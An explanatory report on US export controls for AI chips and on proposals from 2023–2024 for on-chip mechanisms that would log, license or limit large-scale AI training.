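# US government engagement with on-chip AI governance, 2023–2024

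## AI chips, export controls and mechanisms built into hardware

An on-chip mechanism, which researchers also call a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a function in a computer chip or its firmware that reports on, limits or sets conditions on the chip's use. In 2023 and 2024 US officials first considered whether such functions in the chips that train AI systems could help enforce rules on AI. The Commerce Department used an export rule to ask industry for technical solutions, the White House ordered companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, and senators proposed federal oversight of large-scale computing. None of these steps required anyone to build a mechanism into a chip.

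### Chips, clusters and training compute

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. These chips are expensive (NVIDIA's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022), and one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan.

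Developers measure the work that goes into a model as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, set out the calculation from the hardware side:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × training time in seconds × utilization

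Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive or for an earlier calculation to finish.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed near 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, that training would take one H100 about 3,000 years and all 16,384 together a little over two months.

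That speed-up depends on the network, because chips that share a training run must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, adding chips stops helping. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares a training cluster to thousands of factory floors that have to coordinate all the time. Fast chips with poor connections are therefore of limited use for training a frontier model, which is why regulators have cared about the speed of a chip's connections as well as its arithmetic.

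In July 2024, xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Although the concern is what AI models can do, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* for regulating compute because it is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Tens of thousands of chips in a power-hungry building are hard to hide, physical chips are much easier to withhold than data or algorithms, and operations can be counted. The paper concedes that the main weakness of this approach is that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Some specialized models also need little compute to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which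 predicts protein structures, was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations. Compute rules are therefore suited to risks from a small number of very large models and poorly suited to other risks.

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number and a technical description. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item and the destination, and sometimes on who will receive the item or what they will do with it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that face additional license requirements.

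*Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes how the government handles export license applications. BIS reviews each application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and must decide or refer it to the president within 90 days. For some items and destinations, the review begins from a "presumption of denial", which the applicant must provide enough evidence to overcome.

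A license exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license if the shipment meets stated conditions. Those conditions can concern the product itself. For example, one exception that BIS created in 2024 covers certain advanced chips only if they are not designed or marketed for data centers. In principle, a condition could also require a security feature.

Most of these controls apply at the point of sale. The exporter classifies the chip, screens the buyer against restricted-party lists and ships it. BIS can later send officials to check that the chips are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised, but it can't visit every buyer.

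### The October 2022 controls and the gap they left

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to modernize its military, design and test weapons, and monitor its citizens. The rule created two categories, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them.

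A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two thresholds. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. An H100, at close to 1,000 trillion, scores around 16,000. BIS used both thresholds to target chips suited to training, which were powerful and easy to join into large clusters.

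Exporters needed a license to send such chips to China, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The few exceptions covered cases such as repairs and software updates for equipment already lawfully exported. The rule also applied to chips made abroad with certain US technology. BIS expected the new requirements for these items to add about 1,600 license applications a year.

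A separate provision was based on end use. It required a license for a range of goods if the exporter had "knowledge" that they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The provision was already a rule about a computing facility, but it depended on what the exporter knew at the time of shipping.

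Companies soon adapted their chips to stay under the thresholds. NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with chip-to-chip connections slowed to 400 and 300 gigabytes per second. These sales were legal, and BIS could respond by rewriting the thresholds, as it did in October 2023.

No export-control threshold could control what happens to a chip after it is sold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to learn who held AI chips after export or how the chips were being used. The paper describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A new shell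 company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to register, but it can take investigators years to expose it and add it to the Entity List.

Inspections are also weak because they depend on the host government. On the day it released the chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would penalize companies whose governments blocked its checks (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). After 60 days without a check, BIS would put a company on its "Unverified List", and after a further 60-day process it could move the company to the Entity List. This policy gives governments a reason to cooperate, but it does not locate any chips.

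Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China through the end of 2025. The range is wide mostly because people outside the smuggling trade have little information about it. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

CNAS also concludes that officials who cannot tell a harmless user from a dangerous one have to restrict both, so the controls burden many buyers who pose no threat and encourage foreign firms to design products without American parts. CNAS favors on-chip mechanisms, so it has an interest in making the alternative look crude. Still, the Malaysian case and Epoch AI's estimate support its basic complaint that officials lack visibility.

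### The security hardware that chips already have

A chip might be able to supply some of the information an exporter cannot otherwise get about where it is and what it is doing, or it might stop working when an unauthorized person has it. The parts for such a system existed before 2023, and most of them rely on digital signatures, which use a pair of matching keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the data since.

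The iPhone, for example, uses secure boot, a startup sequence in which each program checks the next before letting it load. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor first runs a small program that Apple fixed in the chip during manufacture and that nobody can change afterwards. This program is the root of trust, the part on which the later security checks depend. It contains Apple's public key, which it uses to check Apple's signature on the next program. That program then checks the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone does not finish starting up, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to its factory settings.

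The same method can protect firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware and stays in its memory when the power is off. If a chip accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, the manufacturer decides what firmware the chip will run, even years after selling it. Signed firmware and secure boot could therefore enforce a limit written into firmware, which the owner could otherwise remove by loading a different version.

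In attestation, the chip produces a signed report that an outsider can check. To sign it, the chip needs its own private key. According to Edgeless Systems, a security software company, each H100 has a unique private key burned into tiny fuses during production, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes and signs a digital fingerprint of its firmware. NVIDIA says a customer can then check the resulting report before trusting the chip with sensitive data.

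Such a report by itself establishes only that the chip is genuine and runs authentic firmware. A regulator who also wanted to know which country the chip is in, who owns it or what model it is training would need additional functions.

Security also depends on keeping the private key secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) stresses that the key must exist only inside the protected part of the chip, since anyone with a copy could forge results. In the usual commercial case, the bank or hospital renting an H100 wants its security features to work, but export controls must also withstand a smuggler who wants to defeat those features, has physical possession of the chip, and may have access to a government's laboratories.

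CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) acknowledges that commercial security features are generally not designed for that kind of attacker. It distinguishes tamper-evident chips, which show permanent traces of interference, from tamper-proof chips, which keep interference from succeeding. Tamper evidence is easier to build, but it requires someone to inspect the chip, and inspectors cannot find smuggled chips. The report estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

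### Four places where a rule can act

A government that wants to control large-scale AI training can regulate the chips, the data centers that house them, the cloud customers who rent them, or the developers who train the models.

A rule built into a chip could still work after the chip had been resold three times and shipped to a false address, which a paper license cannot do. Heim and colleagues give the example of chips that can make fast connections only to a small number of others, so that nobody could assemble them into a frontier training cluster. Such chips did not exist when they wrote in March 2024. Besides the problem of tampering, a single chip has little information about the training run it is part of. In a run like Llama 3.1's, each chip performs about one sixteen-thousandth of the work, and its own count of operations does not show whether the run is huge or small.

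Monitoring at the data center can cover more than monitoring on the chip. An operator can count chips, control who enters the building and admit inspectors. Without reading customers' data, it can also see how many chips they use, of what type, when, and with how much internet traffic. Serving a model to the public produces constant traffic, whereas training mostly draws on data stored locally. All of this depends on an honest operator, and the smuggler in Malaysia passed inspection by temporarily using a real data center.

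Rules on chip shipments don't cover cloud computing, which lets a foreign company rent chips in someone else's data center without any chip crossing a border. A know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to establish who is renting the chips and, in some versions, for what purpose. Heim and colleagues suggest applying it only to direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power, so that it wouldn't affect ordinary users. The rule would not cover developers that own their chips.

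The remaining source of information is the developer's own report. The developer knows the most about the run's purpose, the model's design and the data. It can even calculate training compute in advance by multiplying the number of parameters active in the model by the number of units of training data (tokens, for a language model), and then by six. However, the report is only reliable if the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues recommend checking it against the hardware calculation, and they note that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. A signed count of operations from the chip would let a developer back up its figure without handing over its code or data, a use that CNAS proposed alongside export enforcement.

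## What researchers proposed to build into chips, March 2023 to January 2024

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to check the size of a training run, the data the developer used, and what the finished model can do. A count of operations shows only the size. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, released the paper in March 2023, seven months before the October chip rule. Its title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.

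From outside a data center, training a harmless model looks the same as training a dangerous one, because both use the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with centrifuges, which can produce uranium for power stations or, if run longer in a different configuration, for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore inspects facilities in countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shavit wanted a comparable system for AI, which a government could use on its own companies or countries could use on one another.

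The rules could limit training compute. They could also cover what the training data contains, how much of the training uses reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), or how the model scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

### Logging on the chip

A large model has too many weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips, each of which always holds an up-to-date piece of the model. Shavit's firmware would freeze the chip briefly at random times and copy that piece to the owner's own storage. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would match, and save it in memory that only the firmware can write to. An inspector could later read the hash and ask the owner for the piece of the model that matches it.

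The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot would occur could put false weights in memory just before it. In another version of the scheme, the chip would sign each hash, send it to a server that the inspectors trust, and wait for a receipt before resuming work. That version would not suit data centers with no outside connection.

An owner could defeat the logging by loading firmware that doesn't keep logs. To prevent this, Shavit relies on signed firmware and a block on reinstalling older versions. The chipmaker would have to sign only firmware that keeps the logs. NVIDIA had used a similar method to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips.

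A harder problem is that the firmware has no simple way to tell AI training from the other work AI chips do, such as climate modeling. Shavit concedes that until someone solves this, some chips would have to run without the logging firmware, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that an owner lets them monitor. The owner could do forbidden training on the rest.

### How many chips to inspect

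Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips, at the data center or at a neutral site where the owner sends the servers. They would check that each chip's serial number matches the one they requested, which shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. They would then read the log and look for signs of tampering. To catch a forbidden training run, they would need to find only one chip that took part in it.

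Suppose the run takes *H* operations over *T* days, and the owner has *C* chips that each perform *a* operations a day. The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) of those chips. If each chip logs *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and has a snapshot to show for it is

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors must sample at least this many chips over the *T* days:

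s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Take a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations on H100s. To finish in 30 days, it needs about 3,800 of them, or 3.8 percent of the stock of an owner with 100,000. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one during the run, so *q* is about 3.6 percent. A 90 percent chance of catching the run then requires about 63 inspections a month, or roughly 770 a year. Shavit gives these yearly figures for runs of different sizes:

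| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The work grows in proportion to the number of chips and shrinks as the run gets larger, so the scheme is practical for the largest runs but not for small ones. xAI has since trained Grok 4 in a larger run than any in the table. The calculation assumes that chips work at peak speed, so a real run would need more chips or more time and would be easier to catch.

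A snapshot from the first *H* operations does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before breaking the limit. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can set *H* lower and do more inspections.

Several owners could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, so an international inspectorate would have to treat the world's chips as a single stock. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is Shavit's guess, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The guess assumes that governments let inspectors in or send their servers out.

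### Proving how a model was trained

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a piece of a model alone. The developer would therefore keep a "training transcript" for every run, containing the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and a series of saved copies of the full model. The inspector would have to verify that this transcript produces the weights whose hash the chip logged.

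Shavit builds on "Proof-of-Learning", a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model is theirs. The checker picks a few pairs of neighboring saved copies of the model, trains from the first copy in each pair using the recorded data, and sees whether the result comes close to the second. This avoids repeating the whole training run, which would take as much computing as the original and produce different results because of small hardware errors.

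Other researchers had already found ways to fool that method, and Shavit's problem is harder. A developer hiding a forbidden run can work from the true transcript, whereas a thief forging one for someone else's model doesn't know how the owner trained it. The developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the run cost. Shavit defines what a secure method would have to achieve but leaves designing one to future research.

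The paper offers some partial defenses. To stop a developer from passing off one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended, every run would have to start from random weights that an inspector can reproduce. Developers could also log a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the chip will record. This second defense may not work for reinforcement learning in which the data depend on what the model does during training. Developers have used this kind of training much more since 2023.

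The last part of the scheme is a directory of who owns each AI chip, which inspectors would need to draw a fair sample. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so an international body could count chips as they left the factory and record each resale. The directory would miss much of the hardware already in use. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them.

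### The security module and the operating license

A chip in Shavit's scheme generally keeps working even if its owner breaks the rules, and a government imposes any punishment later. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, instead proposed a chip that would stop working. CNAS (2024) released the report on January 8, 2024, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank.

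The proposal centers on a security module, a hardened component that every high-performance data center AI chip would contain. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date and that the chip has a current operating license, if the rules require one. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

The license is a cryptographic key for a single chip. The manufacturer or a regulator issues it for a limited period and must renew it periodically. CNAS compares it to a license key for commercial software. The issuer could refuse to renew it after learning that the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if a user refused a legally required check. The chip would then stop working when the current license expired.

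Petrie (2025) argues for building chips with a "deadman's switch", which shuts the chip down unless fresh authorization arrives, because the owner of a smuggled chip could block an "off" signal. Petrie's design places thousands of small security circuits throughout the chip, each controlling part of the logic the chip needs to work, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating a single module. In the CNAS design, the length of the license determines how long a stolen chip stays useful. With a one-month license, a smuggler who took a chip on the day of renewal could use it for a month.

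However, the issuer cannot tell from the license who has the chip. The smuggler in Malaysia could have kept receiving renewals until someone uncovered the scheme. CNAS therefore adds that governments would need to track who owns data center chips and carry out some inspections. Congress later considered location verification as another source of evidence.

The module would also make software updates compulsory. If researchers found a flaw in the firmware, a user would have to install the corrected version to keep the chip running. Governments could also use these updates to change export rules on chips already abroad.

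### What existing chips could already do

Besides the iPhone's secure boot, CNAS cited Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised, and video games that use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Some companies already sold hardware with operating licenses. AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA chips had many of the necessary features, though no AI chip had all of them. CNAS expected moderate development work to close most of the gaps, except for protection against physical tampering, which accounted for most of the 18 months to four years it estimated.

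In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the security startup Mithril Security demonstrated a way to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model using an Intel processor's security module. An article featuring Fist (2024) cites the demonstration as a sign that the CNAS ideas are not entirely theoretical. However, it restricted a model on an ordinary processor and did not show that an AI chip could resist a determined owner's attempts to bypass its restrictions.

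CNAS proposed introducing the mechanisms in stages, so that early versions could be useful before the hardware was fully secure. Chipmakers would start with firmware updates that put a simple operating license on chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Commerce would treat this as an extra precaution on exports that it planned to allow anyway. Chipmakers would then introduce tamper-evident chips for places that inspectors can visit, and later move toward tamper-resistant chips that don't need inspections.

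### What CNAS asked the government to do

CNAS wanted the president to issue an executive order creating a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The group would work to get on-chip mechanisms into every data center AI chip subject to export controls. NIST would also write technical standards and help fund work outside the chip companies, for example on enclosures that an intruder could not open without stopping the chip.

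The main incentive for industry would be access to foreign customers. Commerce would make what CNAS calls "advance export market commitments", modeled on government promises to buy a vaccine if a company develops it. If a chipmaker added specified security features, Commerce might promise not to extend controls to more countries, or to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost no public money, and chipmakers had a lot of lost sales to recover. But they would have to trust Commerce to keep its promises several years later, and BIS had just rewritten its chip thresholds after one year.

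CNAS also recommended that Commerce tie export licensing to chip security, so that better-protected chips could go to riskier destinations. Under its proposals, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would pay outsiders to find flaws, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing chips. The State and Commerce Departments would seek agreement with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which are important to the chip supply chain.

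CNAS wanted the government to require the features eventually, but did not think officials had to use them immediately. If AI became more dangerous, officials could respond quickly using a mechanism already in the chips, whereas developing the hardware at that point would take months at best and probably years.

### Treaties, smugglers and users' secrets

Shavit designed the scheme mainly for rules that the parties have accepted, while CNAS put export enforcement first and treated international agreements as a later use. Shavit also suggests that checks on how Chinese companies use their chips might allow the United States to relax its export controls. Fist has compared on-chip mechanisms to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and so support treaties limiting them. By April 2025, Aarne and Petrie had concluded in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that a related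 design's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance.

The difference in purpose affects how much tampering a chip must withstand. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", someone who will break the rules only if they can still appear to follow them. A chip's owner, with unlimited physical access, can probably defeat its security, but most attacks leave damage that an inspector would find, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. Tamper-evident chips are therefore enough, at least for a country that wants to remain in the agreement.

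A smuggler has no such reason to appear compliant once the chips are in China, where American inspectors are unlikely ever to see them. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and smuggled chips belong in the openly adversarial one. The lock has to work without inspections in that setting, so the near-term use CNAS recommends is also the one that demands the most of the hardware.

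International verification has a different weakness because both sides must trust the chipmaker. Chinese inspectors checking an American laboratory, for example, would rely on firmware from an American company, which might have left a secret way to turn off the logs. Shavit suggests publishing the designs of the root of trust so that each side can examine them. Google had done this with OpenTitan, and several large chip designers had agreed to adopt another open design, Caliptra.

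Shavit's proposal would let inspectors learn a good deal about each training run without seeing the raw data or the model. Developers would first give them only hashes of the transcript. Later, both sides would use a "trusted cluster", a set of computers with no outside connection, to check the transcript against the hashes and test whether the run followed the rules. Only the results would leave the cluster. Shavit acknowledges that it would be difficult to build computers that two rival governments both trust.

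A basic operating license would reveal much less, because the issuer needs to identify the chip but not the work it is doing. The separate function CNAS proposed for verifying a developer's count of operations could also confirm which dataset a training run used. The CNAS report rejects secret monitoring and back doors. In a December 2024 follow-up, CNAS (2024) contrasted Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects a device's owner, with the Clipper chip, a 1990s National Security Agency design that let the government decrypt private communications.

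An operating license lets its issuer shut down someone else's data center, even without any monitoring, and a foreign customer could reasonably object to that. Heim and colleagues describe a possible safeguard, which they call speculative. Several parties would share cryptographic control of a "start switch", much as some nuclear weapons take more than one person to unlock. They apply the idea to risky training runs, but it could also keep a single government or company from controlling license renewals.

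### Contacts with officials before the October 2023 rule

The October 2023 chip rule came out twelve weeks before *Secure, Governable Chips*, so the report cannot have been the rule's source. In the report, CNAS cites the rule's request for comment as evidence of government interest and as a reason for chipmakers to begin early. An earlier CNAS paper, on chip smuggling, appeared on October 27, 2023, ten days after BIS released the rule. CNAS's formal comment on the rule (CNAS 2024) is dated February 21, 2024.

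Shavit's paper was public in time for BIS staff to have read it, but no known public record shows that they did, or that BIS received a draft of the CNAS report. Any influence on BIS can only be inferred from the dates and the similarity of the ideas. Shavit thanks both Fist and Heim for feedback, so the researchers working on these ideas knew of one another's work.

On March 8, 2023, Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, advised a Senate committee to consider rules for tracking both the location and the use of powerful AI hardware, in testimony titled *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023). He had worked at the White House, on the National Security Council and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An on-chip mechanism might supply the information such rules would require, but he did not suggest building one.

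The next day, former national security officials and technologists announced a letter to the White House council overseeing subsidies for American chipmaking. They proposed minimum security standards and "on-chip checkpoints", according to Business Wire's *National Security Professionals & Technologists Call on White House’s CHIPS Council* (2023). The letter was about keeping hackers out of chips, though the phrase "on-chip checkpoints" sounds close to Shavit's idea. Semafor's *Ex-FBI officials lay out security demands for companies* describes the letter's main request as a certification process, by 2026, for chips in critical infrastructure and national security systems.

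The closest match came at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 19, 2023, four weeks before the rule (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Senator Maggie Hassan called for AI to run only on "hardware that has intrinsic protections" against harmful behavior. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied that he knew of no clear way to do this and that it would need basic research. Hassan asked for more than either proposal offered. Shavit's chip would record training for later inspection, and the CNAS chip would check a license, but neither would determine whether a model was behaving safely.

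At the same hearing, Jeff Alstott of RAND recommended that owners report computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that the export control agency had only about 300 employees and faced a budget cut, which would make automatic enforcement attractive. Senator Mitt Romney had heard proposals to track powerful chips and restrict where they go, but didn't know whether they were realistic.

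Alstott, like Matheny, had worked on the National Security Council and in the White House science office before joining RAND, which published its own working paper on hardware mechanisms in January 2024. Both could therefore have known the officials working on AI policy. But they had left government, and had come from the White House rather than BIS, so their career history does not establish that anyone carried a proposal for on-chip mechanisms to the people who wrote the rule.

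## The October 2023 export rule asks for technical solutions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) released the October 2023 chip rule on October 17 and published it in the Federal Register on October 25. Most of the rule tightened the controls of October 2022. At the end of the preamble, BIS asked the public seven questions. In question 2, it asked for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed for frontier training. BIS might then exempt chips with such a limit from the controls.

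### Why the new rule covered more chips and buyers

The 2022 controls did not cover NVIDIA's A800 and H800 because of their slower connections to other chips. In October 2023, BIS wrote that some chips below its thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to CSIS, the test of connection speed was also weak because a manufacturer could understate that speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later.

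BIS announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the rule, that it was dropping connection speed as a criterion. (In a reply to one commenter in the preamble, BIS wrote that it was keeping the criterion, but the legal text of 3A090 does not contain it.) Total processing performance, a more exact version of the 2022 measure of processing power, became the main test:

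total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length

A multiply-and-add operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula contains a 2 because the chip industry counts this as two operations.

BIS also introduced performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could match a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones.

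Under the new rule, a data center chip needed a license for the restricted countries if it scored at least 4,800, as before, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. For example, a chip that scored 2,000 needed a license if its circuits covered 300 square millimeters, which gave it a density of about 6.7, but fell outside 3A090 if they covered 800 square millimeters, which gave it a density of 2.5. CSET, a Georgetown research center, explains that low density usually indicates an older, less efficient design, which makes training a large model more expensive.

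For some chips just below these limits, exporters to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they needed a license. BIS expected about 3,000 such notifications a year.

The rule also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third countries or using data centers there. BIS would presume denial of license applications for countries under a US arms embargo and approval for the others, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in an embargoed country or Macau. CSET thought the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, would probably get a license for an H100, while Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary would probably not.

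These tests apply to one chip and one buyer at a time. In reply to a comment about the benefits of trade, BIS wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes. A chip with a reliable technical limit would make judging buyers less important, because none of them could use the chip for the largest training runs.

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, gave a related reason at a briefing on November 6, 2023. According to an edited transcript, WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she said that the existing controls limit the capabilities of individual chips, but a developer can reach the capabilities of concern by networking many chips together. BIS wanted help finding solutions that could "place hard limits on the number of chips in a network".

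### The example of a fixed set

In Question 2, BIS asked about preventing the training of "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. Kendler gave weapons modeling as an example of a capability of concern. BIS did not say how much training compute would make a model "large".

It did describe one possible solution. A company would sell a product containing AI accelerators, ordinary processors and network cards. Up to 256 accelerators inside the product could exchange data at high speed, but transfers between the product and anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) in at least one direction. A group of chips connected this way is called a fixed set.

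The cap applies to the product as a whole. If each accelerator instead had its own 1 GB/s connection, a set of 256 could send 256 GB/s, not far below the speed of an H800's connections, and the cap would do little.

A cap in one direction could be enough, because sets that share a training run must both send and receive updates, and a slow link either way would slow the exchange. Leaving the other direction uncapped could help ordinary customers, for instance by letting them load large video collections quickly.

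An owner might try to avoid the cap by taking accelerators out of their sets and connecting them to a fast network. BIS suggested that each device could provide a cryptographic signature to the other devices in its set. A device could then block fast connections to anything without a valid signature. Each device would store its private keys in a "tamperproof silicon root-of-trust".

BIS did not explain how the hardware would enforce the speed limit. A signature identifies a device but does not slow its traffic. The network cards would presumably need a fixed maximum speed, and the other devices would have to reject any card without one. Repairs would also be hard to secure. When one of the 256 accelerators failed, the manufacturer would need a way to add a replacement to the set, and an attacker who learned to imitate the manufacturer could use the same process to add extra chips.

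The devices in a fixed set would only have to check one another, so they would need no contact with a regulator and would reveal nothing about the owner's work. By contrast, Shavit's firmware keeps a log for inspectors, and the CNAS security module needs a current license. The fixed set's limit would also still apply after resale or smuggling, although ordinary chips without it would be as easy to smuggle as before.

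BIS also invited other hardware-based designs. It asked for specific proposals that would be "difficult to circumvent", and for comments on how long they would take to bring to market, what they would cost and how much demand the products would have.

Kendler described a hard limit on the number of chips in a network, which is stricter than this example. In the example, an owner could connect any number of fixed sets, but only through slow links.

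### What one set could train

BIS gave no calculation to explain why it had chosen 256 accelerators or 1 GB/s, but a rough one shows what the numbers would do. Assume that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an H100, and runs at 40 percent utilization. The whole set then performs

256 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that speed, one set would need the following times for training runs of different sizes:

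| Training run | Operations | Time on one fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 5 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 years |
| Run at the reporting threshold in the October 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ | 31 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 155 years |

In three months, a set could perform about 8 × 10²³ operations, two to three times as many as training GPT-3 required. This is consistent with BIS's aim of still allowing AI training "at a small or medium scale".

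Some models of concern could be small enough to train on one set. AlphaFold 2 could have been trained on one in less than two weeks, and the set would not prevent anyone from training a specialized model of that size for weapons research.

A limit on the number of chips becomes looser as chips get faster. With chips five times as fast, a set of 256 could finish the GPT-3 run in one week and a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six years. BIS would have to reduce the number of chips it allowed in new sets, or limit the combined speed of a set instead. It could not easily shrink sets that companies had already sold.

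### What happens when an owner connects several sets

The slow outside link is meant to keep owners from combining sets of chips into a frontier training cluster. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so if an update to each weight takes two bytes, a full update is 350 gigabytes. Sending it over a 1 GB/s link would take about six minutes, compared with just over one second at 300 GB/s, the speed of an H800's connections.

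Suppose an owner divides the GPT-3 training run between two sets, which exchange all their updates after each of 100,000 training steps. The calculations would take about two and a half weeks, half as long as on one set, but the transfers would take more than a year. The owner would finish much sooner by using only one set.

Developers can divide the work in other ways, but if training pauses during each exchange, the second set would save no time unless they cut the transfer time by a factor of more than 20. Training methods that need little communication weaken the assumption behind the cap. If the sets exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the transfers would take less than a day in total.

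The same link would be fast enough for many other purposes. Judging by its size and training compute, GPT-3 was trained on about 290 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, a set could load that data in about 20 minutes. It could also load a trained copy of GPT-3 in six minutes and then answer users' text questions, which take up very little data.

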